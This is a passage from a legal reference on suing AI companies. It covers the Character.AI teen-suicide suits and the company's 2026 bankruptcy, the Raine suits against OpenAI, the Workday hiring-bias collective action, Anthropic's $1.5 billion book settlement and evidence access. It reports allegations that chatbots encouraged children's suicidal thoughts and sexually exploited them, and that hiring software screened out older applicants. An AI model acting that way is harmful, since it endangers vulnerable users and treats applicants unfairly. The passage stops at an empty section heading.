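Even with the DEFIANCE Act, a victim could collect little from a defendant with no money. A defendant can also run out of money while a claim is under way, as the company behind Character.AI did. The app lets people chat with AI characters based on celebrities, fictional figures or their own inventions. From October 2024, families sued the company over children who had died by suicide or been seriously harmed after using the app. Two years after the first suit, the company was bankrupt.

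### Megan Garcia's suit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died on 28 February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, Character Technologies, in federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024. She alleged that the chatbot's messages had made him emotionally dependent, exploited him sexually and encouraged his suicidal thoughts.

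Garcia also sued the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Google did not run the app, but in 2024 it rehired both founders in a deal worth about $2.7 billion. The families named Google as a defendant because of that deal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*.

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. On 21 May 2025, seven months after Garcia filed, Judge Anne Conway let most of it go ahead, including claims against Google. She held that Garcia could use product liability law to challenge the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. Lawyers in later suits could cite her ruling, but an early decision by one trial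 judge binds no other court, so eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* overstates the litigation's effect when it credits it with establishing that chatbot apps can be products.

The parties agreed to settle on 7 January 2026, seven and a half months after the ruling. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability. Garcia had waited 14 and a half months from filing and just over 22 months from her son's death. That was quick compared with the other suits described so far, such as Doe's suit against her classmate, which was still open after 20 months.

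The company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's. Another came from the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died in November 2023. They sued in September 2025 and had an agreement within four months. Conway's ruling probably helped them, because the defendants already knew that one judge had allowed similar claims to proceed.

Garcia's case was due to go to trial in November 2026. If she had refused to settle, the company's bankruptcy in October would have halted her claim against it a few weeks before the trial. She avoided that by settling, but no jury has decided whether the app caused her son's death, and no appeal court has reviewed Conway's reasoning.

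### The terms a child accepted

Other families had to argue over whether they could sue in court. In September 2025, a Texas mother who had also sued Character Technologies testified to a US Senate subcommittee as Jane Doe. She said the company had forced her into arbitration under terms that her son, who is autistic, had supposedly accepted at 15. She also said that the terms capped the company's liability at $100, and that the company declined to take part in the arbitration after winning the dispute over it. The company disputed her account of the $100 cap.

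Minors can usually cancel their contracts, but a court may leave it to an arbitrator to decide whether that right defeats an arbitration clause. In *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), a girl who had joined Snapchat at 11 argued that her age freed her from its arbitration clause. A federal appeals court held that the arbitrator had to rule on that argument. When a child has died, the parents may also have their own wrongful-death claim, and states disagree on whether the child's agreement binds parents who never accepted it.

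A company can gain time by seeking arbitration even if it loses. If a federal judge refuses to send a case to arbitration, the company can appeal at once, and under *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023) the judge must pause the case until the appeal ends. A family whose case is sent to arbitration generally can't appeal immediately.

Arbitration has some advantages for a grieving family. It is private, it can be quicker than a lawsuit, and the company usually pays most of the arbitrator's fees. But families get less access to the company's documents, have no jury, and can rarely appeal. The privacy also keeps other families from learning from the result. If an arbitrator had agreed with Garcia about product liability, Juliana Peralta's parents might never have seen the decision.

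### A company with more debt than buyers

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under a court's supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. The company owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In court papers, the company blamed high costs, "potential litigation related liabilities" and regulators' attention.

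The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of the bankruptcy, because Character.AI would have needed a rescuer even if nobody had sued it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, but its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. In August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

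Character Technologies' assets went to two buyers. Disney offered $20 million for "certain Company claims" and a permanent licence to some of the company's intellectual property, and nobody outbid it. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made an opening bid of $10 million for the app, including its brand, AI models and user accounts. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the LLC was one day old when Character Technologies chose it. After the auction its bid stood at more than $32 million, according to Character.ai's own statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). If Disney pays entirely in cash, the two sales will bring in $44.7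 million in cash.

### What the bankruptcy does to a family's claim

An automatic stay took effect when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. It stops people from suing the company over events before the filing, continuing existing suits or collecting judgments. The company asked the court to restate the stay in an order that would apply worldwide (Rijo, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*, 2026).

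A family can ask the bankruptcy judge to lift the stay. Judges are more willing to do so when an insurer would pay any award, since that takes less from other creditors. If the limitation period runs out during the stay, the family gets at least 30 days after the stay ends to sue the company.

The stay does not stop a state from enforcing its consumer-protection law, but the state has to join the other creditors to collect money. Kentucky can therefore continue the suit it filed on 8 January 2026, in which the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) accuses the company of encouraging suicide and self-injury and exposing minors to sexual conduct.

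To get any money from the company, a family normally has to file a proof of claim, a form stating how much the company owes them and why, by a court-set deadline called the bar date. According to Troutman (2025), a law firm's guide for creditors, the company must list its debts and mark any that it considers contingent, unliquidated or disputed. Creditors whose debts are listed without any of those marks don't need to file, but those whose debts are marked lose their claims unless they file in time. A family still suing has to file because its claim is disputed, since the company denies fault, and unliquidated, since nobody has fixed the sum.

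The published dates mostly concern the sale. They come from the court-approved notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) and the company's December statement.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 October 2026 | The company files and the automatic stay begins |
| 18 November | Last day to object to the sale |
| 24 November | Last day to bid |
| 1 December | Auction |
| 7 and 8 December | Court hearing on both sales, moved from 3 and 4 December |
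| About 31 December | The company expects to complete the sales |

The December statement gives no bar date, the deadline for filing claims. Courts usually set it in a separate order, so a family that has not settled needs to check the court documents on the website run by Stretto, the firm handling claims. Governments get at least 180 days from the bankruptcy filing, which runs to about 10 April 2027. Private creditors have no such minimum and may have to file earlier.

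A bankruptcy judge cannot decide how much a wrongful-death claim should receive. A federal district court decides that, and the family keeps any right it has to a jury. The bankruptcy judge can estimate the claim for other purposes, such as voting on a plan to distribute the money. A family may therefore wait for a trial while the other creditors argue over how much money to set aside for its claim.

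The order of payment in bankruptcy is unfavourable to families. Lenders with collateral are paid first, up to its value. The costs of the bankruptcy are paid next, including lawyers, bankers and the suppliers who keep the app running, followed by debts to which Congress gave priority, such as some wages and taxes. Congress also gave priority to the claims of people injured by drunk drivers, but not to those of people harmed by a defective product. A family's claim therefore ranks below all of these, level with unpaid software bills and ahead of shareholders.

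Suppose $24.7 million of the sale money goes to lenders, costs and priority debts, leaving $20 million. If the ordinary creditors and the families each hold $50 million of claims, both groups get 20 cents on the dollar. A family with a $5 million claim would receive $1 million. These figures are invented, but the costs could be high. If the company kept losing money at August's rate, running it from the filing to the end of December would use more than $20 million.

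Families who settled in January are safer if they already have their money. If the company still owed them some of it in October, they are probably ordinary creditors for that part. The bankruptcy estate can also sometimes take back money the company paid on old debts in the 90 days before filing, which here means from 14 July. Payments by Google should not be at risk in that way.

### A sale free of old claims

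Both buyers want assets "free and clear", so that people with claims against the old company cannot pursue the new owner. At best, the families could then claim a share of the sale money. The signed contract for the app goes further by letting the buyer refuse to close unless the court finds that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The federal appeals court that covers Delaware has allowed such sales to cut off claims by people the old company had harmed. It did so for employees' discrimination claims in the bankruptcy of the airline TWA.

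It is harder to say what happens to people who do not yet know they have a claim. In the area that appeals court covers, a claim can arise when a person is exposed to a product, even if the injury appears later. A girl who used Character.AI at 14 in 2025 and becomes seriously ill in 2027 may find that her claim belonged in the 2026 bankruptcy.

A court cannot fairly cut off a harmed user's claim without giving her reasonable notice. Character.AI told the court that its roughly 163 million past and present users were not creditors, and that even emailing them would cost too much. It planned to inform them through its blog and app. It posted the sale notice on its blog on 5 November, 13 days before the deadline for objections. In the General Motors bankruptcy, an appeals court in New York let drivers sue the new company over defective ignition switches because the old one had known of the defect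 and had not told them about the sale. A harmed Character.AI user could make a similar argument, particularly if the company had records of her conversations about suicide. The New York decision does not bind a Delaware judge, and winning the argument would only let her begin her case.

If the way the new owner runs the app hurts someone after the sale, the new owner is liable. But it is a newly formed company. It belongs to a fund run by a New York investment firm, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). The fund would not normally have to pay the company's debts.

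The sale could also affect evidence. The company says that the accounts and data of under-18 users will not go to the buyer. That protects children's privacy, but a parent would need a child's conversations to prove a claim, and those will stay with a company that has sold its business. Parents thinking of suing should ask a lawyer to demand that the company preserve the conversations.

The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia have so far had limited influence on the sale. In October they asked for nine conditions on any buyer, such as proper age checks and a chance for users to delete their data first. November's draft sale contract contained none of them, and the judge had already indicated that he would overrule objections to the sale rules (Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The states can still ask him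 to write protections into the final order.

### Google and the founders

The bankruptcy stay normally protects only the company, so a family can keep suing Google, Shazeer and De Freitas. The January settlements, which the founders joined, do not end other families' claims, according to Gibbs Mura, a law firm seeking those families as clients. Kentucky has also sued the founders.

Bankruptcy judges sometimes extend a stay to other defendants when suing them would in practice mean suing the company, for instance because the company has promised to pay their legal costs. The founders may have such a promise. But under *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the company's bankruptcy plan cannot permanently cancel a family's claims against Google or the founders without the family's consent. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to let the drug company's bankruptcy shield its owners, the Sackler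 family.

Google can pay any likely award, but the case against it is harder. Families must show that Google's own conduct contributed to the harm, through its technology or through knowing help, and no jury has tested that theory. Another theory is that Google took over the start-up and so inherited its debts, but that claim might not belong to the families. In *In re Emoral* (2014), the appeals court that covers Delaware held that a similar claim belonged to the bankrupt company, which could settle it for all its creditors. Disney bought "certain Company claims", so the families' lawyers have reason to check whether this claim is among them.

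The 30-day extension covers only claims against the bankrupt company. A family that waits for the bankruptcy to finish before suing Google could miss the limitation period, although many states give a child extra time to sue.

### Raine and the suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, found long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. On 26 August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court, four and a half months after his death and about three months faster than Garcia. They also had better evidence at the start than Garcia, who told the Senate subcommittee that Character Technologies had withheld her son's last messages from her as trade secrets. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025, four of them over deaths.

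Unlike Character Technologies, OpenAI can keep raising money. Jason Koebler of 404 Media, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, thinks many AI companies have costs like Character.AI's, but that OpenAI and Anthropic keep finding new investors. In the test at the start of this reference, this changes the share of an award that a claimant can collect. A $5 million claim with a 40% chance of winning and $600,000 in costs is worth an average of $1.4 million against a solvent company (0.4 × $5 million − $600,000). If creditors get 20 cents on the dollar, the same claim loses an average of $200,000.

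A solvent company can also change its product. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, although nobody can show that the suit was the reason.

Causation is no easier to prove against a company with money. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said he had already been thinking of suicide, had broken its terms of use, and had been directed to help by ChatGPT more than a hundred times. The Raines will have to persuade a jury that the conversations were a substantial cause of his death. OpenAI's terms also contain an arbitration clause, so a family suing the company may face the same argument that the Texas mother did.

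A rich defendant can also afford to investigate the family. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial, along with photographs, videos and eulogies. The family's lawyers called this harassment. OpenAI's lawyers probably wanted witnesses to his state of mind, since evidence of another cause of his distress would help the defence. A judge might accept that a few friends had relevant evidence, but that does not require a full list of mourners. Families can ask the judge for a protective order narrowing such requests, but they then have to spend time and money on a dispute about their child's memorial.

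Character Technologies made similar demands. The Texas mother told the senators that the company had compelled her son to testify under oath while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of the people treating him. A parent deciding whether to sue has to weigh demands like this against a payment that may be years away.

The Raines appear to have had no verdict by early December 2026, fifteen months after they filed. California's courts aim to finish ordinary civil cases within two years, which would be August 2027 for the Raines, but judges can allow more time for complex cases. An appeal would probably add more than a year. A ruling on one family's claim could help the others, but each family would still have to prove what the chatbot did to its own child.

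### Are the courts too slow for AI?

In *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026), Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that delay favours whatever has become normal, and that lawmakers should not rely on private lawsuits to set the basic rules. He points to the copyright suit that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. By May 2026 the court record had more than 1,300 entries, and the trial court was still far from a decision. Meanwhile, companies had invested enormous sums on the assumption that their training methods were legal. A judge who might have ruled against them in 2023 would now have to endanger a large industry to do so.

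The death claims are a fair test because they are newer and less complicated, and for the first families the courts moved fast enough to matter. Garcia had a ruling on the main legal question within seven months. In October 2025, a year after she sued and before anyone had paid her, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s.

Later claimants did worse because a lawsuit against Character.AI could move more slowly than the company's collapse. The company went from a $1 billion valuation in 2023 to an auction in 2026. Wilf-Townsend discusses courts falling behind a growing industry, but not this problem. Settlements have also slowed the development of the law. The families with the most advanced cases reasonably settled, leaving open whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

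His preferred remedies include more work by regulators, but in this case the states were slower than a private plaintiff. Garcia sued in October 2024, got a ruling, and settled on 7 January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports, citing the states' court filing, that several states began investigating after her suit. Kentucky was the first to sue, the day after she settled. The others were still negotiating when the company went bankrupt.

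The best reply to Wilf-Townsend is that a private claimant doesn't need an official's permission to start, and her suit can produce facts and pressure that later lead officials to act. Courts can also move quickly when they choose to. Wilf-Townsend himself notes that a judge promptly blocked the US Department of Defense from labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that juries in California and New Mexico returned major verdicts against Meta and Google over social media.

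His case for clear rules and faster procedure is stronger. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, less than a year after Garcia sued. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets an injured person claim $1,000 per violation, or actual losses if they are greater, plus legal fees. California also already lets claimants under 14 in injury or wrongful-death suits ask for priority, and the court must then normally set a trial within 120 days. Adam Raine's parents do not qualify. Extending that rule to parents suing over a child's death would cost the state little and give families a better chance of reaching a jury while the defendant can still pay.

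## Group claims against Workday and Anthropic

A death is a large enough loss for one family to sue over alone, but many other AI harms are smaller and reach thousands of people through the same software. For these, a group claim may be the only affordable way to sue. Two group claims in the federal court in San Francisco have moved at different speeds. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, in February 2023, alleging that its tools screen out older, Black and disabled applicants. In March 2026 other applicants were still signing up to join him. Three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, in August 2024 for downloading pirated copies of their books. A year later Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and authors began receiving money in November 2026.

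### Mobley's hundred rejections

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025). He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday, and that all of them turned him down. Employers on the platform can switch on AI features such as Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in a job advert with those in an application and gives the employer a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

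His claim rests on disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, whether or not anybody intended it. A tool that favours recent graduates could have a disparate impact on people over 40 without using anyone's age.

Mobley would have had a weak case against any one of those employers, since each rejected him once and may have had a better candidate. Workday was the only company involved in all the rejections, but employment law mostly regulates employers, and Workday was not the one hiring. The court dismissed his first complaint but let him revise it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination laws, backed him when Workday asked the court to dismiss the revised complaint.

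In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's main claims go ahead. She accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as he alleged, they had handed its software part of the job of rejecting applicants. She contrasted this with an employer that sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and refuses to interview the oldest. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because it would have had no part in the choice.

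The EEOC has since deleted the guidance it relied on. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. That leaves claims like Mobley's mostly to private claimants and the states.

### Finding the members

A class action normally covers everyone in the group unless they opt out. Federal age claims instead use a collective action, which covers only people who opt in, so someone has to notify potential members. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over.

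At this stage, Lin asked only whether Mobley had plausibly alleged that the members were alike in a way that mattered. She found that he had, because the same recommendation system had allegedly assessed all of them, and whether it harmed older applicants was a question common to the whole group. Workday wanted her to demand more proof, since the two sides had already exchanged some evidence. She refused, partly because a defendant could then win by withholding important documents until after the ruling.

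Workday also objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform during the period, so notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that an allegation of widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. But she limited the group to applicants whom Workday's AI had evaluated and not recommended hiring, and only if the employer received that result or the software rejected the application automatically.

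An applicant can't tell whether the employer had switched on the AI features, what rating she got, or whether anyone saw it. Workday can tell which customers switched the features on, but its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data without the customer's consent or a court order. It may not know applicants' ages, so Lin suggested using clues such as graduation year.

Workday then asked to keep its customer list secret. Lin's proposed solution, in the court's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025), had three stages:

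1. Applicants fill in an online form naming every employer they have applied to through Workday since 24 September 2020.
2. An outside administrator compares those names with a confidential list of employers that used the AI features, along with common misspellings, and tells matching applicants that they may join.
3. The lawyers ask the employers what the software recommended for each person who joined.

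Lin thought Workday should pay for the manual matching in the second stage, because only Workday had wanted the secrecy. Mobley's side would pay for the notice and publish it on social media rather than on Workday's platform, where the applicants had applied.

Joining would also reveal each person's name to the employers, so someone still looking for work would be telling companies she might apply to again that she was suing over their hiring software. People who stayed out are not bound by the result. But federal law gives a person at most 300 days after a rejection to complain to the EEOC, so the collective action was probably the last chance for someone turned down in 2022.

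The deadline for joining was 7 March 2026, according to a press release from Mobley's lawyers, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks (2026). Callaham wrote in Forbes that the case could become the largest collective action in US history (*Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism*). The day before the deadline, Lin ruled on another Workday motion, to dismiss parts of the latest complaint. Bussing summed up the ruling's effect as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. More than three years after Mobley filed, no court had decided whether the software discriminates.

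### Differences that could break up the group

After both sides finish gathering evidence, Workday can ask Lin to break up the group, and she will then examine the evidence more strictly. Under the tentative plan, the claimants will have to show that Workday's AI did not recommend them. If they fail, each will have to continue alone, and few could afford to.

Workday can point to several differences among the applicants and employers. Mobley and the four people who joined him early were not qualified for every job they applied for, sometimes left clues to their age out of their applications, and got some interviews. Employers also used different features. One of them, the Assessment Connector, allegedly learns what kind of person each employer prefers, so it could disadvantage older applicants at one company and not at another. Workday's lawyers say it only links employers to other companies'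 AI. Lin answered that a single practice can be discriminatory overall even if some branches of a business show no effect. She compared the case to one against the retailer Costco, in which another judge had accepted nationwide statistics on promotions.

Lin's reasoning works better for an order to change the software than for damages. To get an order, an older applicant needs to show only that she had to compete on unequal terms and expects to apply through Workday again. Her qualifications could matter for damages, which Lin suggested the court might decide person by person at the end. Suppose the bias took away an applicant's 2% chance of getting a job that would have left her $25,000 better off. Her expected loss is $500, and proving it from her application and those of her competitors would cost far more. Federal age discrimination law doesn't set a fixed sum for rejected applicants,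 so she would have to prove her loss.

### A list of 482,460 books

The authors suing Anthropic, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, did not need that kind of proof. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training AI on books could be lawful but that downloading pirated copies to build a library was not, so the surviving claim was about how Anthropic got the books. Anthropic has said that it did not train its commercial models on any of the pirated files it downloaded from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror.

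Because downloading leaves a record, the lawyers could match the pirated files to commercial book numbers and copyright registrations and produce a list of 482,460 works. Anyone can check in a minute whether a book is on it. Authors did not have to show that they had lost sales, because US copyright law provides statutory damages for books registered in time. These damages normally start at $750 per work and go up to $150,000 for deliberate copying, so the total for the whole list would be between about $362 million and $72 billion.

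Both sides had reason to settle. The authors risked years of appeals or getting nothing, because Anthropic had asked an appeals court to undo the group's certification and an enormous award might have been unconstitutional. Anthropic risked a verdict it might not survive. In August 2025 they settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, four times the usual minimum.

Anthropic could also pay, though in four instalments. AI Law Wiki lists them as $300 million by October 2025, $300 million after final approval, $450 million by September 2026 and $450 million by September 2027. The authors would have depended on the company staying solvent for two years, a risk the Character.AI families know about. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made the last instalment due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to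 authors* (2026).

In 2025, Workday's lawyers could not work out a reasonable settlement amount because nobody knew how many people were in the group or what each had lost. Workday, like Anthropic, could afford a large settlement, so ability to pay does not explain the difference between the cases.

### From the deal to the first payment

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The company running the claims process had gathered addresses from more than 170 publishers, authors' groups and book databases. It sent 506,194 potential members notices that were not returned, covering 99.5% of the listed works. By April, rightsholders had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3%. *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), from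 Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about scams, cites estimates that participation in class actions averages below 10%. Comparing the two rates slightly overstates participation in this settlement, because the 91.3% counts works instead of people and one publisher can claim thousands of books.

The lawyers for the class first asked for $300 million, then lowered their request to $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín thought even the lower figure was a windfall, since it was almost seven times their normal bill for the hours worked. She awarded $101.6 million, 6.8% of the fund. The cut from $187.5 million added about $195 to the payment for each claimed book. After fees, expenses, a reserve for administration and $15,000 for each lead author, about $1.38 billion is left, or roughly $3,130 for each work claimed by April. Unclaimed money does not go back to Anthropic.

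That money took 15 months from the deal to reach people. TAA (2026), an association of textbook authors, said payments had to wait until the appeal period ended on 19 August. Some law firms appealed, but only over the lawyers' fees, according to Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026). The administrator then had to settle each claimant's share. A book often has an author, a co-author and a publisher, and their claimed percentages have to match. Claimants had 30 days to contest the figures, and Hershberger's *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* (2026) reported a payment window of 1 to 15 November.

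The first payments were delayed by about a week, to the week of 23 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. Each undisputed book earned $2,203.56, about 70% of its total. Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases, calculated in *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026) that a second payment of about $930 would follow. By default, author and publisher split the money for a traditionally published book equally, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, so many authors will have received about $1,100 so far. The British publisher Bloomsbury received a first payment of £7.2 million, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026).

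If the owners of a book disagree, they receive nothing until they agree or a court-appointed official decides, with no appeal. This seems a reasonable tradeoff for paying everybody else quickly.

### People the list left out

The settlement ended claims over Anthropic's past copying of every listed book, even if the author did nothing about the notices. The owners of about 40,000 unclaimed works therefore lost the right to sue over that copying and got no money. Only 350 valid requests to opt out arrived on time, covering 1,802 works. Martínez-Olguín rejected most of the late ones, including one from an entertainment lawyer whose office had stamped a notice as received in May. She accepted one from an author in Mexico who had suffered a stroke, spoke Spanish and could not understand the notice.

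The settlement excluded owners who had not registered their books in time. Many of the more than seven million pirated copies Anthropic downloaded were duplicates, but a large number were of books excluded for this reason. Some authors learned only through the settlement that their publishers had failed to register their copyrights as their contracts required, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement*. The Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) says the most substantial objections came from people outside the settlement. Martínez-Olguín held that outsiders had no right to object but noted that they could still sue. Without registration, though, they cannot get statutory damages and would have to prove a loss that may be a few dollars. Authors whose publishers breached their contracts by not registering may do better to sue the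 publishers.

The settlement also preserves claims about what Claude writes. An author who thinks Claude reproduces her novel can still sue, but she would have to prove her claim individually.

### Who holds the evidence

Anthropic's downloads were fairly simple to establish, but the claimants against Workday need to know how its software behaved inside thousands of companies. Cen and colleagues examined this problem in their study of evidence in AI cases. They analysed the arguments in past and pending disputes to explain how companies resist disclosure, but they can't establish how often this works because the disputes were not a representative sample.

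The arguments against disclosure fall into two groups. The first is objections to the request itself. A company may argue that a general description of the system is enough, that existing tests already show it works, or that the system did not make the decision. A California court accepted the first two arguments when it refused to give a defendant the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA program. A New Jersey court disagreed in a similar case. The defence there could point to another DNA program whose code revealed a design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt, and TrueAllele's developer was an author of six of its seven published tests. Officials used the third argument in a Canadian visa case, describing their software as a way of displaying information, and the court didn't let the applicant see the officers' working notes.

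Companies also object to handing over evidence because of trade secrets, their users' privacy, and the work involved. In the newspapers' copyright suit against OpenAI, the company let the newspapers' lawyers search its training data on machines it had set up. The lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching when their results disappeared. They blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed the way the lawyers had used the machines.

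Workday has used several of these arguments, saying that its tools do not recommend anyone, that customer contracts keep the data confidential, and that the group is too large. Lin allowed the notice anyway. She did not demand more evidence at the start, so Mobley did not have to produce evidence he could not yet access. He still needs that evidence for the next stage.

Cen and colleagues list seven things that one side usually has and the other lacks. The right-hand column applies them to Workday.

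| Source of unequal access | What Mobley's side would need |
|---|---|
| Models | A working copy of the tools, to run test applications through |
| Data | The records from which the tools learned |
| Documentation | Internal papers on design choices and any tests for age bias |
| Logs | The ratings the tools gave, and what employers did next |
| Expertise | Statisticians and engineers with no tie to the industry |
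| Computing power | Enough to re-rate a large sample of applications |
| Infrastructure | The software needed to run and analyse the tools |

One kind of access can often replace another. If Workday refused to disclose its code, its logs might be enough, because they could show, for example, that people over 40 get "low" ratings twice as often as others. Submitting pairs of applications that differ only in graduation year would be a weaker substitute. It would reveal whether the tool reacts to signs of age, but not whether it favours skills that older workers list less often. The logs would show the disparity in either case, so they are the evidence most worth fighting for, although much of what happened after the rating is recorded in the employers' files.

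Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for judges deciding a claimant's request for access. First, the judge denies the request if the claimant could already prove the claim without it, or could not prove it even with everything the company has. Second, the judge divides the benefit of the requested access, measured as what it would cost the claimant to obtain the equivalent herself, by the risk to the company in dollars. That ratio must be at least as high as the ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce the alleged harm. Third, the company may offer a substitute that works equally well.

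Suppose Mobley's lawyers asked for five years of ratings, with a benefit of $20 million and a risk to Workday of $5 million, a ratio of 4. If the minimum were a sample of ratings, with a benefit of $6 million and a risk of $1 million, its ratio would be 6. The full request would fail because its ratio is lower, and the lawyers could ask for the sample. These figures would be hard to establish, because Workday would estimate its own risk and Mobley could not recreate Workday's private records at any price. The first and third steps seem more useful to a judge than the arithmetic. New European rules on evidence, which a later section covers, ease proof more directly.

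### Scale and individual proof

Legal scholars have also considered when AI makes a group claim easier. AI lets a company treat many people at once, which favours group claims, but also lets it treat each person differently, which counts against such claims. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let female employees sue as one class, largely because thousands of managers had made separate decisions about pay and promotion. If a single program had made those decisions, the women would have had a common cause to point to. Lin applied similar reasoning to Workday's recommendation system. Chatbots make group claims harder because each customer has a different conversation instead of reading the same web page, which is one reason the Character.AI families sued separately.

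Some proposed solutions change who is liable. If the company that built a tool can be held liable, claimants can argue about one design instead of each employer's use of it. Lin's ruling that Workday could be the employers' agent makes this possible. The authors who sued Anthropic had a similar advantage because the company downloaded all their books in the same way, whereas claims about Claude's output would differ from book to book.

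Legislators can also reduce what each group member has to prove about the cause of their harm. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant argued that an AI assessment of his video interview was a lie detector test, which Massachusetts bans employers from requiring. On that theory, everyone who took the test has a claim, whatever their score. Illinois's biometric privacy law works similarly.

Another proposal is to estimate the group's total loss and divide the compensation among everyone who might have been harmed. Suppose a biased tool gives "low" ratings to 1,000 older applicants, and a fair one would have given them to 800. Bias accounts for 200 ratings, but nobody can say which, because two equally fair tools might reject different people. If each lost chance was worth $500, the company would owe $100,000 and each of the 1,000 would get $100. The company pays for the harm it did, but the 200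 people harmed get a fifth of their loss and the other 800 get money they were not owed. Courts have been reluctant to do this in cases over toxic products, where it is also difficult to identify who was harmed.

A group can have a claim that none of its members has alone. Removing one obscure novel from a model's training data would change nothing, so its author can't say the company profited from her book in particular. But removing all such novels might ruin the model. Giving the authors a share of the profits on that basis would require stretching current law somewhat.

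A fixed sum for each applicant would do the most to make claims over hiring software payable, because nobody would have to prove who would have got the job. At $1,000 each, the amount Illinois sets for a negligent privacy violation, a million applicants would be owed $1 billion, and Workday's lawyers talk of hundreds of millions of applicants. A lower sum or a cap on the total would make such a law easier to defend in court, and even $50 paid automatically would be more than most rejected applicants can expect now. None of these changes would help applicants whose terms of use send disputes to individual arbitration, because US courts generally enforce clauses that waive group claims.

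## Claims without a lawyer in British Columbia's online tribunal

A group claim makes a small loss worth suing over by spreading the cost across many people. The Canadian province of British Columbia has instead made it cheaper to bring a small claim alone. Its Civil Resolution Tribunal opened in 2016, works almost entirely online and expects people to represent themselves. In February 2024 it ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 to Jake Moffatt, a passenger misled by the airline's chatbot. Since January 2024 the tribunal has also decided claims over intimate images, one of which led to a long dispute with X.

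### Moffatt and the chatbot

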